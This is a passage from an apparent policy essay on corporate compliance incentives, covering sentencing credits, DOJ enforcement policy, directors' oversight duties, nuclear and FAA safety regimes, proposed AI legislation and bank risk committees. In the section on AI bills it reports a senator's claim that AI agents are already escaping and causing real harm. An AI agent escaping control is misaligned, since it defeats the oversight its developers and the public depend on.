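In the ordinary case, the credit lowers the score from 5 to 2 and the multipliers from 1.00–2.00 to 0.40–0.80, a 60 percent reduction. In the invented example above, that would make monitoring worthwhile, because the expected cost would be 41, compared with 50 for a company that didn't monitor. With a 37.5 percent reduction, the cost of monitoring would exceed its benefit, since the expected cost would be about 61. Arlen later argued, in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2012), that the guidelines offer large companies too little reward for policing themselves.

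Other rules make the credit hard to get. A company loses it by unreasonably delaying its report of the offence to the authorities. It also normally loses the credit if a senior manager, or the person running the programme, took part in the offence, condoned it or was wilfully ignorant of it. A company whose senior manager was involved in one of these ways can still get the credit, but only if the compliance officer reports directly to the board, the programme found the offence before outsiders did or were likely to, the company promptly told the authorities, and nobody running the programme was involved.

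A company that reports its offence before an investigation is imminent, cooperates fully and accepts responsibility has 5 points taken off its score, compared with 3 for having a compliance programme. In the ordinary case, this brings the score to 0 and the fine to between $500,000 and $2 million. The deduction for a programme would not lower that range further, but a company without a programme may never find the offence it would need to report.

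### How few have received the credit

In the first 30 years of the guidelines, about one in ten sentenced organisations had some kind of compliance programme, but only 11 organisations received the reduction for an effective one. The latest figures are similar. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*, courts sentenced 110 organisations in fiscal 2025 and applied the fine formula to 36, one of which had an effective programme. The Commission's detailed tables show that none received the credit for reporting its own offence. Judges ordered 18 of the 110 to set up a programme.

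The convicted companies are unusual, so these figures do not show that the incentive to have a compliance programme does not exist. About two-thirds had fewer than 50 employees, and only 7 percent were publicly traded. In 24 of the 36 cases, someone with substantial authority had joined in the offence, condoned it or wilfully ignored it, which usually rules out the credit or creates a presumption against it. Environmental crimes, the most common kind, fall outside the fine formula. Most importantly, the Commission counts only convictions, so its data leave out any company that persuaded prosecutors not to charge it, perhaps because its programme was good.

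### What prosecutors ask

Prosecutors have more influence over compliance departments than judges do. They can decline a case, or sign a non-prosecution agreement, in which they agree not to charge a company that keeps certain promises. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, they file the charge and drop it later if the company has kept its promises. In all three cases the company avoids a conviction, which can cost it far more than the fine if it depends on government contracts or a licence.

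The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) is the current guide for prosecutors in its Criminal Division. Prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme both at the time of the offence and at the time of the charging decision, so a company can still help itself by improving the programme after the offence. The Department tells prosecutors to ask whether the programme is well designed, whether it has the resources and power to function, and whether it works in practice. It gives them no formula for this and tells them to take account of the company's size, industry and other circumstances.

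The September 2024 revision of the Justice Department's corporate compliance guidance added questions about AI. In a speech printed in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance*, a department official said the questions came from an instruction the deputy attorney general gave that March. According to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Best Practices for Addressing the DOJ's Expectations for AI Risk Management*, prosecutors ask about AI in both the business and the compliance programme. They ask, for example, how the company guards against insiders misusing AI, what controls keep a system to its intended purpose, and what baseline of human decision-making the company uses to assess it.

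In March 2026 the department adopted its first corporate enforcement policy for all its prosecutors. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, prosecutors will decline to prosecute a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates and puts things right, unless there are aggravating circumstances. According to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, a second tier offers no outside monitor and a fine 50 to 75 percent below the low end of the guideline range. In the earlier example, that would reduce $10 million to between $2.5 million and $5 million or, for a company with the programme credit, $4 million to between $1 million and $2 million. The policy is fairly close to what Arlen and Kraakman proposed, since most of the reward depends on reporting and cooperating.

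The Department of Justice (2026) issued separate guidance on 3 December 2026 for companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which it calls "super intelligence". Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the nine-page memo creates no new legal duties and requires no particular compliance structure. Companies should be ready to explain what their AI is authorised to do, which tools they use to track its risks, and how managers learn of and respond to incidents. Prosecutors may give credit for a compliance programme that devotes suitable attention to AI "even if it fails to prevent misconduct", especially if it caught the problem early enough for the company to fix and report it. Merely instructing an AI system to follow the law doesn't show that a programme is effective.

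The memo treats a misbehaving AI system differently from a misbehaving employee. Hilton was guilty because of what its purchasing agent did, regardless of what its managers wanted. Under the memo, unplanned behaviour by an AI system doesn't by itself make a company criminally liable, and prosecutors will look for wilful participation or wilful blindness by people. A company therefore faces less criminal risk when its software breaks the law than when a salesman does, so it may have less reason to monitor the software. But it also has less reason to avoid finding out what the software did, and that incentive was the problem Arlen and Kraakman described.

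### The directors' duty of oversight

Criminal penalties fall on the company, but Delaware corporate law puts some pressure on directors through suits that shareholders bring on the company's behalf.

In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), a case about price-fixing by employees of an electrical equipment maker, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors didn't need a system for finding wrongdoing until something made them suspicious. Chancellor William Allen moved away from this in *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million after the government accused it of illegally paying doctors for referrals. Allen approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but he wrote that a board must try in good faith to set up a system that brings it information about compliance. One of his reasons was that no sensible director could ignore the sentencing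 guidelines, given the size of the penalties and the reductions available.

Allen called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a shareholder to win on, because directors would be liable only for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight. The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Shareholders must show either that the directors completely failed to set up any reporting system, or that they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. The directors must have known that they were not doing their job, so carelessness isn't enough. The court also treated this duty as part of the duty of loyalty, which matters because Delaware companies can shield directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

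For years judges threw out nearly all these claims at the start. But in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let one go ahead in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The company had safety manuals and underwent inspections, and its managers had received positive tests for listeria. But the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it, and nothing in its minutes showed that anyone had told it about the tests. The court considered food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. It held that compliance work lower down in the company didn't show that the board had tried to oversee food safety.

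The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, applied this to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn looked for signs that the board itself paid attention to safety. According to the shareholders, no committee was responsible for safety, the board didn't regularly discuss it, managers reported on it when they chose to, and neither whistleblowers' complaints nor employees' safety concerns had a set route to the directors. Zurn also found it plausible that the board had ignored the first crash as a warning. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to take the shareholders' well-pleaded facts as true. The case settled before trial for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. The settlement also included promises such as adding a new director with safety experience.

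In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit over the hacking of SolarWinds, whose software had given the attackers a way into its customers' systems. The committee in charge of cybersecurity had not reported to the full board for more than two years. The court considered this poor oversight but not bad faith, and stressed that the shareholders had not shown that the company broke any law. In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the same court held that officers also owe a duty of oversight, which could apply to a chief compliance officer. In 2025 a trial that included oversight claims over Facebook's privacy failures ended in a settlement on its second day.

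Judges still dismiss most of these suits. Shareholders have to allege bad faith in detail before they can question anyone under oath, so they rely on documents they can demand from the company. A 2025 amendment to Delaware law largely confined such demands to formal records, such as minutes and board papers. This gives a board good reason to set up a safety committee, put safety on the agenda and record the discussion in the minutes, but much less reason to ensure the discussion is good, since a sincere but poor effort satisfies the duty.

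If a frontier developer's model caused a disaster, shareholders could use *Marchand* to argue that safety was mission critical. After the SolarWinds ruling, though, their case would probably be stronger if the company had broken a safety law than if it had only misjudged a danger.

### Cosmetic compliance

Kimberly Krawiec attacked the whole approach in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). She observed that American law, in fields from environmental law to health care, reduces a company's liability if it has internal compliance structures, presumably because lawmakers think these structures reduce misconduct. She found little evidence that they do. If they don't, companies face weaker penalties for the same misconduct and spend money on codes and training whose main use is to look good to courts and customers.

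Like Edelman, Krawiec blames incomplete laws, which leave interested groups to fill the gaps. Managers want inexpensive protection from liability, while lawyers and compliance consultants want demand for their services. Neither group has much reason to ask whether the training works.

One reply is that abolishing the credit would bring back the problem in the invented example, where a company that looks for crime pays more than one that doesn't. Krawiec's point doesn't solve that problem, but it suggests being careful about what earns the credit. A prosecutor can easily see whether a company reported an offence, handed over the evidence and identified the people responsible, and a company can't fake this with written policies. It is much harder to tell whether a training programme changed anyone's behaviour. The case for the guidelines' 5 points for self-reporting is therefore stronger than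 the case for their 3 points for a programme.

The other reply is that officials can learn to tell real programmes from cosmetic ones. The Justice Department tries to do this by asking whether a programme works in practice, and the tiny number of sentencing credits at least shows that judges don't grant them to every company with a code of conduct. But I wouldn't infer from this that judges can tell the difference, because refusing every company would produce much the same figures.

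The law professor Sean Griffith objects to prosecutors shaping companies' governance at all, while Arlen and Marcel Kahan have defended a limited version of the practice.

### Do programmes or monitors reduce violations?

Counting detected violations is a poor way to test a compliance programme. In the invented example, monitoring cut the true number of offences from 10 to 6, while detected offences rose from 1 to 1.8. A researcher who had only the enforcement record would conclude that the programme had increased offending. The count can also make a programme look better than it is, if a company with an impressive programme attracts fewer inspections.

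Early studies of compliance programmes had discouraging results. In *Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (2002), Marie McKendall and colleagues compared large American companies' ethics programmes with their records of workplace safety violations, and found no sign that the programmes reduced violations. Christine Parker and Vibeke Nielsen's *Corporate Compliance Systems* (2009), a survey of about a thousand large Australian businesses, was slightly more positive. Businesses with formal systems handled competition and consumer law somewhat better, but managers' commitment and the resources they provided also mattered. The businesses reported on themselves, so they probably overstated how well they did.

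Environmental law offers better evidence, because inspectors visit plants whether or not the company reports anything. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American facilities that had reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency and promised to police themselves. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), they found that these facilities went on to improve both their legal compliance and their environmental performance. But in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), they found that facilities were more likely to keep their promises under heavy regulatory surveillance, and less likely if they had made them under an explicit threat of sanctions or already had a poor record. Prosecutors mostly obtain such promises under threat and from companies with a poor record, so the promises they obtain may be less likely to be kept.

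Some evidence also supports hotlines. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, used records from a large hotline supplier and found that companies whose staff made more internal reports later had fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. Staff at well-run companies may be more willing to speak up, so the hotlines may explain only part of this result. Still, the finding suggests that a board should worry more if its hotline receives few reports than if it receives many.

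The evidence on monitors is thinner. A monitor is an outsider, often a former prosecutor, who spends a few years checking whether a company is keeping its promises, at the company's expense. Judges sometimes appoint one, but more often the company accepts one in a deal with prosecutors. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Justice Department had no measures of whether its deferred and non-prosecution agreements were helping to reduce corporate crime. In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said that 10 to 20 percent of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the department before. That figure doesn't separate companies that had monitors from those that didn't. Comparing the two groups fairly would be difficult, because prosecutors tend to send monitors to the companies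 they trust least.

Monitors' reports could show more, but most remain confidential. When a customer of the bank HSBC asked to see its monitor's report, a federal appeal court ruled in 2017 that the public had no right to it. The department's Corporate Enforcement Section will now oversee companies' compliance with criminal settlements, according to *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* (Appel, 2026). A single office with all the files could compare similar companies with and without monitors and publish the results, if the department allowed it.

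## Licensing nuclear plants and aircraft

Prosecutors usually look at a company's compliance department after something has gone wrong. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, looks at the equivalent department before a reactor starts, and can refuse the licence if it isn't satisfied. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must also approve an aircraft design before airlines can fly it, but relies much more on the manufacturer. The FAA authorises employees of companies such as Boeing to decide, on its behalf, whether parts of the design meet the rules.

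### Independence from cost and schedule

In 1970 the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, added 18 quality assurance criteria to its licensing rules as Appendix B. Quality assurance means making sure that safety equipment is designed, built and maintained properly. Under the version of Criterion I that CustomsMobile (a site that reposts federal regulations) checked in August 2026, the staff who do this must have enough authority and freedom to identify problems, recommend solutions and verify that the solutions are carried out. They must also report to managers senior enough to give them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".

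Suppose an inspector at a half-built plant finds a bad weld, and repairing it would delay the opening by a week. If the inspector answers only to the construction manager, whose bonus depends on the opening date, this probably breaks Criterion I, even if the manager is honest and repairs the weld. Because plants differ in size and type of work, the rule lets each company choose its own structure, including which department the inspector belongs to, as long as quality staff have the required freedom and direct access to the managers they need.

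The licence makes this enforceable. According to the NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance*, a company must describe how its quality programme will satisfy Appendix B, and must control later changes. The company needs the NRC's agreement before making a change that would weaken its commitments. A separate rule forbids licensees from punishing employees for raising safety concerns.

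### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted, although little radiation escaped. A relief valve in the cooling system had opened, as it should have, and then stuck open. A control room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, while the operators cut back the emergency supply because they believed the system was too full.

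Appendix B had not covered the relief valve, because it applied only to equipment classed as "safety-related". The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the relief valve was left out of this class because there was a second valve behind it, and the second valve was left out because the relief valve was in front of it. The NRC later planned to extend quality assurance to all equipment important to safety. Its staff estimated that this would cost the industry and the agency a combined $22.25 million, and gave the plan high priority.

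Kemeny's commission also found that Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the reactor, had not passed on a warning from one of its own engineers. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at another of its reactors, Davis-Besse in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling too soon. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Early in 1978 a Babcock & Wilcox engineer, Bert Dunn, wrote that operators needed new instructions. Another department had doubts about the advice and nobody settled the question, so the company had still not sent the instructions when the valve stuck open at Three Mile Island a year later.

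The commission recommended that every nuclear operator have a separate safety group reporting to senior management. The NRC then told companies applying to run new plants to have at least five full-time safety engineers on site who reported to a senior official outside power production. Regulators rarely specify an internal safety unit in this much detail.

### Peer pressure among operators

In December 1979 the utilities set up their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other utilities inspects each plant, grades it and reports to the utility's chief executive. INPO can't fine a company or close a plant.

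Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why the utilities listened to INPO anyway. Another bad accident might have turned the public against every reactor in the country, so each company had a stake in how well the others ran their plants. At a yearly meeting, INPO told the chief executives, in front of one another, how their plants compared. The industry's mutual insurer also considered INPO's grades when setting premiums.

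Rees's most striking case is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where operators slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. The NRC ordered it to shut down in March 1987, and early the next year INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a damning letter to the owner's board. The company's two top executives soon left. INPO's pressure thus reached the company's leadership only after the NRC had closed the plant. Rees accepts that INPO's influence depends partly on the backing of a regulator.

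Plants ran more reliably in these years. In the early 1980s the average reactor had several automatic emergency shutdowns a year, and a decade later it had about one. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the NRC was also tightening its rules and placing inspectors at every plant, and because owners lose money when a reactor is idle. The economist Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety did not get worse, and by some measures improved, after electricity deregulation gave plant owners more reason to pursue profit.

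INPO's work is also hard to judge because its reports are confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold its copies from a campaign group.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, found a hole the size of an American football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the cooling water, which was at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch.

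The plant had quality staff subject to Criterion I, regular visits from INPO, and NRC inspectors on site. The NRC had generally considered it a good performer, but signs of trouble had been appearing for years. Rust particles clogged air filters so fast that staff had to change them every day or two, and photographs from 2000 showed reddish deposits running down the lid. Engineers had proposed cutting openings in the structure around the lid so staff could inspect and clean it properly, but managers had repeatedly put this off.

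The owner, FirstEnergy, concluded afterwards that managers had focused on production and done the minimum the rules required. It wrote a separate report on why its quality assurance staff had not prevented the damage. Criterion I protects checkers who object to what managers are doing, but it doesn't help much if the checkers have become as used to the rusty deposits as everyone else.

Cost and schedule also influenced the regulator. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order that would have made FirstEnergy shut down Davis-Besse by the end of December and look for cracks in the reactor's lid. The company wanted to wait for its planned refuelling at the end of March, and the two sides compromised on mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had accepted the delay largely to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy.

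The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, the agency's largest fine up to then. In 2006 the company admitted that employees had misled the NRC about earlier inspections, and paid $28 million under a deferred prosecution agreement. The two-year shutdown cost it far more, about $600 million including repairs and replacement power.

### How the FAA delegates its checks

A nuclear plant's quality staff work only for the company, but some of an aircraft maker's employees also act for the government. This is delegation, a regulator's authorisation of a company's own employees to carry out checks on the regulator's behalf. The FAA's version is called Organization Designation Authorization. Forecast International, a market research company, describes it as allowing manufacturers to perform certain regulatory functions under the FAA's supervision. It works roughly as follows:

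1. The manufacturer applies to set up a unit. It shows the FAA that it has qualified staff and submits a manual of procedures. The FAA approves the manual and decides which functions the unit may perform.
2. The manufacturer selects employees as unit members. They stay on its payroll.
3. For each new design, the manufacturer writes certification plans that explain how it will show that the aircraft meets each regulation. The FAA chooses which approvals to keep for itself and which to delegate.
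4. The manufacturer's other engineers carry out the tests and calculations.
5. A unit member examines this evidence and decides, on the FAA's behalf, whether it shows compliance. This decision is called a finding.
6. The FAA issues a type certificate for the design. Unit members at the factory may also certify that each finished aircraft is fit to fly.

Boeing has had its authorisation since 2009, according to Aviation News' *FAA panel condemns Boeing safety culture*. Before that, the FAA appointed individual Boeing engineers, who dealt directly with FAA specialists. The new system let Boeing choose the engineers and put its managers between them and the FAA.

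### The 737 MAX

In both of the 737 MAX crashes that led to the shareholders' suit against Boeing's directors, a faulty sensor set off software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down until the pilots lost control.

Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only at high speed, and only when two different measurements showed it was needed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far and allowed a single sensor to trigger it. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight test staff had known about this change, but that key FAA certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they had not. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing's unit.

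In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that a pilot would respond in about four seconds. In 2020, a House committee found that several unit members had known about the test, but it found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA.

The committee also published the results of a 2016 Boeing survey. Of the unit members who replied, 39 percent perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The survey doesn't show that pressure changed any particular finding about MCAS. But Boeing had a strong financial reason to present the MAX as a small change from the previous 737, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly it.

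Delegation was only part of the problem, because even if the FAA had kept every approval, its engineers would have needed Boeing to tell them the design had changed.

### Reform since 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires the FAA to approve new unit members who work on type certification. Supervisors who interfere with a unit member's work face penalties, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems like MCAS. The act also ordered a review by outside experts and a rule on safety management systems.

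The expert panel reported in February 2024. Its members came from the FAA, airlines, unions and other aerospace companies, and they conducted more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of documents, according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*. The FAA published the report, which made 27 findings and 53 recommendations and described a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff over safety. Employees who check Boeing's aircraft questioned whether they could raise problems without retaliation (Koenig, 2024), and some of them belonged to the delegated unit (Patient Safety Learning, 2024).

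Boeing had by then reorganised the unit so that its members no longer reported to the managers whose work they checked. The panel thought this had reduced opportunities for interference, but found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through pay and the rankings that decide who is laid off first. Boeing said it would review the findings and urged employees to speak up. In September 2024 the FAA accepted all the recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the agency and two for both, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

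A safety management system is a company-wide process for identifying hazards, deciding what to do about them and checking that the response worked. Boeing already had one voluntarily, but the panel found that people across the company didn't thoroughly understand its procedures. A statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee called for a system "with teeth". The FAA's final rule, issued in April 2024, requires large aircraft manufacturers to have such systems and gives existing manufacturers until 2027 to comply. Each company must name an executive who is accountable for the system and give employees a confidential way to report hazards. This is management-based regulation, and Boeing's experience before the rule suggests that writing procedures is easier than getting employees to understand them.

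In January 2024 a panel blew off a new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. In response, the FAA capped production and sent more inspectors to the factories. In September 2025 it proposed fines of $3.1 million, much less than the price of one aircraft, for hundreds of quality violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that during those months a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had decided didn't comply, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. Congress had outlawed this kind of pressure three years earlier.

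The FAA nevertheless renewed Boeing's authorisation in June 2025 for three years. That September it let Boeing resume certifying some finished aircraft, a task the agency had taken away for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Boeing and the FAA began certifying aircraft in alternate weeks, which lets the agency compare the aircraft Boeing passes with those its own inspectors examine.

### The company's knowledge and the company's payroll

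The main argument for delegation is that the people who know most about a new aircraft work for the company that designed it. They have seen the failed tests and know which calculations were difficult. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the delegated work itself. At the time, roughly 45 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 unit members at Boeing, or more than 30 members per FAA employee.

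But the manufacturer also decides those experts' pay and promotion, and loses money when they delay an aircraft. A unit member who objects may hold up a delivery that colleagues have spent months preparing. Rules against interference help when someone leaves a record of a threat, but are less useful when a unit member learns which objections make managers impatient.

The safety record can be used to argue for or against delegation, but the American record is weak evidence of how well delegation works. American airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, while Boeing was certifying much of its own work. But both MAX crashes happened abroad, and most accidents have little to do with whether a design met the rules.

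The FAA could keep delegating routine work, such as checking a familiar type of seat, and make more of the findings itself when a system is new or a single failure could destroy the aircraft. The 2020 law moves in this direction. The FAA still needs enough specialists to recognise these systems, because they can look fairly routine on paper, as MCAS did.

### Proposals to license AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to withdraw the licence. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would have made developers register with an independent oversight agency. Blumenthal hoped to pass licensing rules by the end of the year (TechYes, *Sen. Blumenthal hopes to pass AI legislation by year’s end*), but Congress didn't. In 2025 the two senators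 introduced a bill that would require developers to submit information to the Department of Energy before deploying an advanced system (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025).

Researchers disagreed from the start about licensing AI models. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments might need to license the most capable models, because developers can ignore voluntary standards. They also warned that licences could protect established companies from competition. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that training would become too cheap for licences to keep powerful models from people who would misuse them, and that licensing would concentrate the industry in a few companies.

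Congress considered several alternatives in 2026. In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create an AI Risk Board. The text published by Warner's office (2026) covers models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, and models that someone could modify to do so. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, the board would set technical thresholds, best practices and standards for documenting models.

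In September, Warner and Senator Brian Schatz introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would instead create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). In the House, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft, according to ArcaMax, a news site. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would have the government license outside auditors rather than developers.

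| Proposal | Before release | Work inside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Obtain a licence | Run programmes for risk management, testing, data governance and incident reporting |
| Warner–Schatz bill, September 2026 | Give the board access at least 45 days ahead | Put a safety plan in place, follow the board's technical and security standards, and report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if they pose an imminent threat to national security |
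| House draft, 2026 | Publish a safety report | Accept audits by licensed outsiders and report the hazards they find |

The terms Roll Call has reported from the Warner–Schatz bill don't include a licence. A developer would have to give the board access to a model and wait before releasing it, but would not need the board's approval.

On 29 September, the day technology executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. A single senator can block this procedure, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, did, so the result doesn't show how the Senate would have voted. Warner had expected the objection, telling reporters five days earlier, "Probably won't happen" (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). He promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety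 bill*).

Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state AI laws, and warned against legislating hastily during a race with China. But he was also working on his own bill about catastrophic risks with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, which Gold (2026) had described earlier that month in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. A draft from Senate negotiators, apparently of the same bill, would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That power would be closer to a licence than anything Roll Call describes in Warner's bill.

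Schatz argued that standards should be compulsory because companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would not put safety ahead of their share price. In an interview with Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, he added that AI agents were already escaping and causing real harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups made a similar argument in a letter to the Senate, which called for binding government standards, independent auditors to check compliance, and freedom for states to go further. Londono (2026), writing about a different Senate proposal in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal law would help only if it replaced the states' rules, because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing.

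The House draft avoids one weakness of the FAA's system because the auditors would not be the developer's employees. Critics in the industry objected that the audits could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner. The auditors would also know less about a model than the people who trained it, and they might be lenient with a developer that could replace them the next year.

None of these proposals, as reported, contains anything like Criterion I. Under them, a developer could let the managers who set the release date write the safety plan. Congress could forbid that in a sentence or two without deciding which tests a model must pass, which experts can't yet agree on. Davis-Besse suggests that such a rule would not be enough alone, but it would give safety staff a legal basis for objecting to a rushed release.

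Peer pressure would probably be weaker among AI developers than it was among nuclear operators. Most utilities in the 1980s had a local monopoly and lost nothing by helping one another, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and may gain when a rival has to delay a model.

A new AI Safety Board would also face the FAA's staffing problem. If it couldn't test a model thoroughly in 45 days, it would have to rely on the developer's own results. The developer's testers would then do much the same job as Boeing's unit members, but without the legal protection from interference that Congress gave them in 2020.

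## Bank risk committees after the 2008 crisis

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress and the Federal Reserve, which supervises the parent companies of American banks, required large banks to have risk committees and chief risk officers. Some banks already had both, while others had to add them by a fixed date. Researchers could therefore compare the two groups, a more direct test than the history of nuclear plants or aircraft makers allows.

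### What the rules required

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010. Section 165 required every listed bank holding company (a parent company that owns a bank) with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee with at least one risk management expert, according to RMA (2020), an association for bank risk managers. The Act did not explicitly require a chief risk officer. The Federal Reserve added that requirement for companies with at least $50 billion in assets, according to *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019). The Fed proposed the rule in 2011, completed it in March 2014 and gave banks until 2015 to comply.

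Bank rules specify much of the risk committee's structure, whereas nuclear operators can choose where their quality staff sit in the company. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies* (2023) requires the committee to deal only with risk management, meet at least once a quarter and keep records of its decisions. Its chair can't have worked for the company in the previous three years, and one member must have experience of managing risk at a large, complex financial firm.

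The chief risk officer, who leads the second line in the three lines model, oversees risk limits across the company. This officer reports directly to both the chief executive and the committee, so the chief executive should not be able to keep a warning from the directors. The company must also set the officer's pay in a way that is consistent with an objective assessment of risk. These rules determine who must monitor risk and who must be told about it, but they do not cap the amount of risk a bank can take.

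In May 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for requiring a risk committee from $10 billion to $50 billion, and the Fed rewrote its rules to match in 2019. Companies with $100 billion or more follow a parallel set of rules with extra duties on liquidity, the ability to pay out cash when customers ask for it. According to the eCFR's *§ 252.31 Applicability*, a company that grows past $100 billion has about a year to comply.

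### Banks with stronger risk functions

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studied 72 listed companies among the 100 largest American bank holding companies. The 72 companies held 78 percent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. The paper scored each bank's risk oversight for every year from 1994 to 2009, using annual reports and other filings. The score combined six features, such as how important the risk officer was in the company, how much financial experience the directors had and how often the risk committee met.

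They compared the scores with "tail risk", the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. A bank whose shares fell by an average of 6 percent on those days has a tail risk of 6 percent.

Banks that scored higher for the strength of their risk function in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk during the crisis in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a stronger risk function in one year tended to have lower tail risk in the next, even after Ellul and Yerramilli controlled for lasting differences between banks.

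A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and give its risk officer more authority, so the officer may not be the reason the bank is safer. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this. Banks that had high tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions than other banks over the next decade, and did not catch up. This suggests that a bank's business model is fairly fixed and shapes both its risks and its controls.

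Like the employers that set up diversity committees, a bank can change its attitude over time. After a bad year, for instance, it might both sell risky assets and promote its risk officer. Further statistical tests suggested that such changes of attitude could not explain the whole result, but Ellul and Yerramilli accept that it is very difficult to separate their effect from that of the risk officer's position.

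### Banks that had to add a committee

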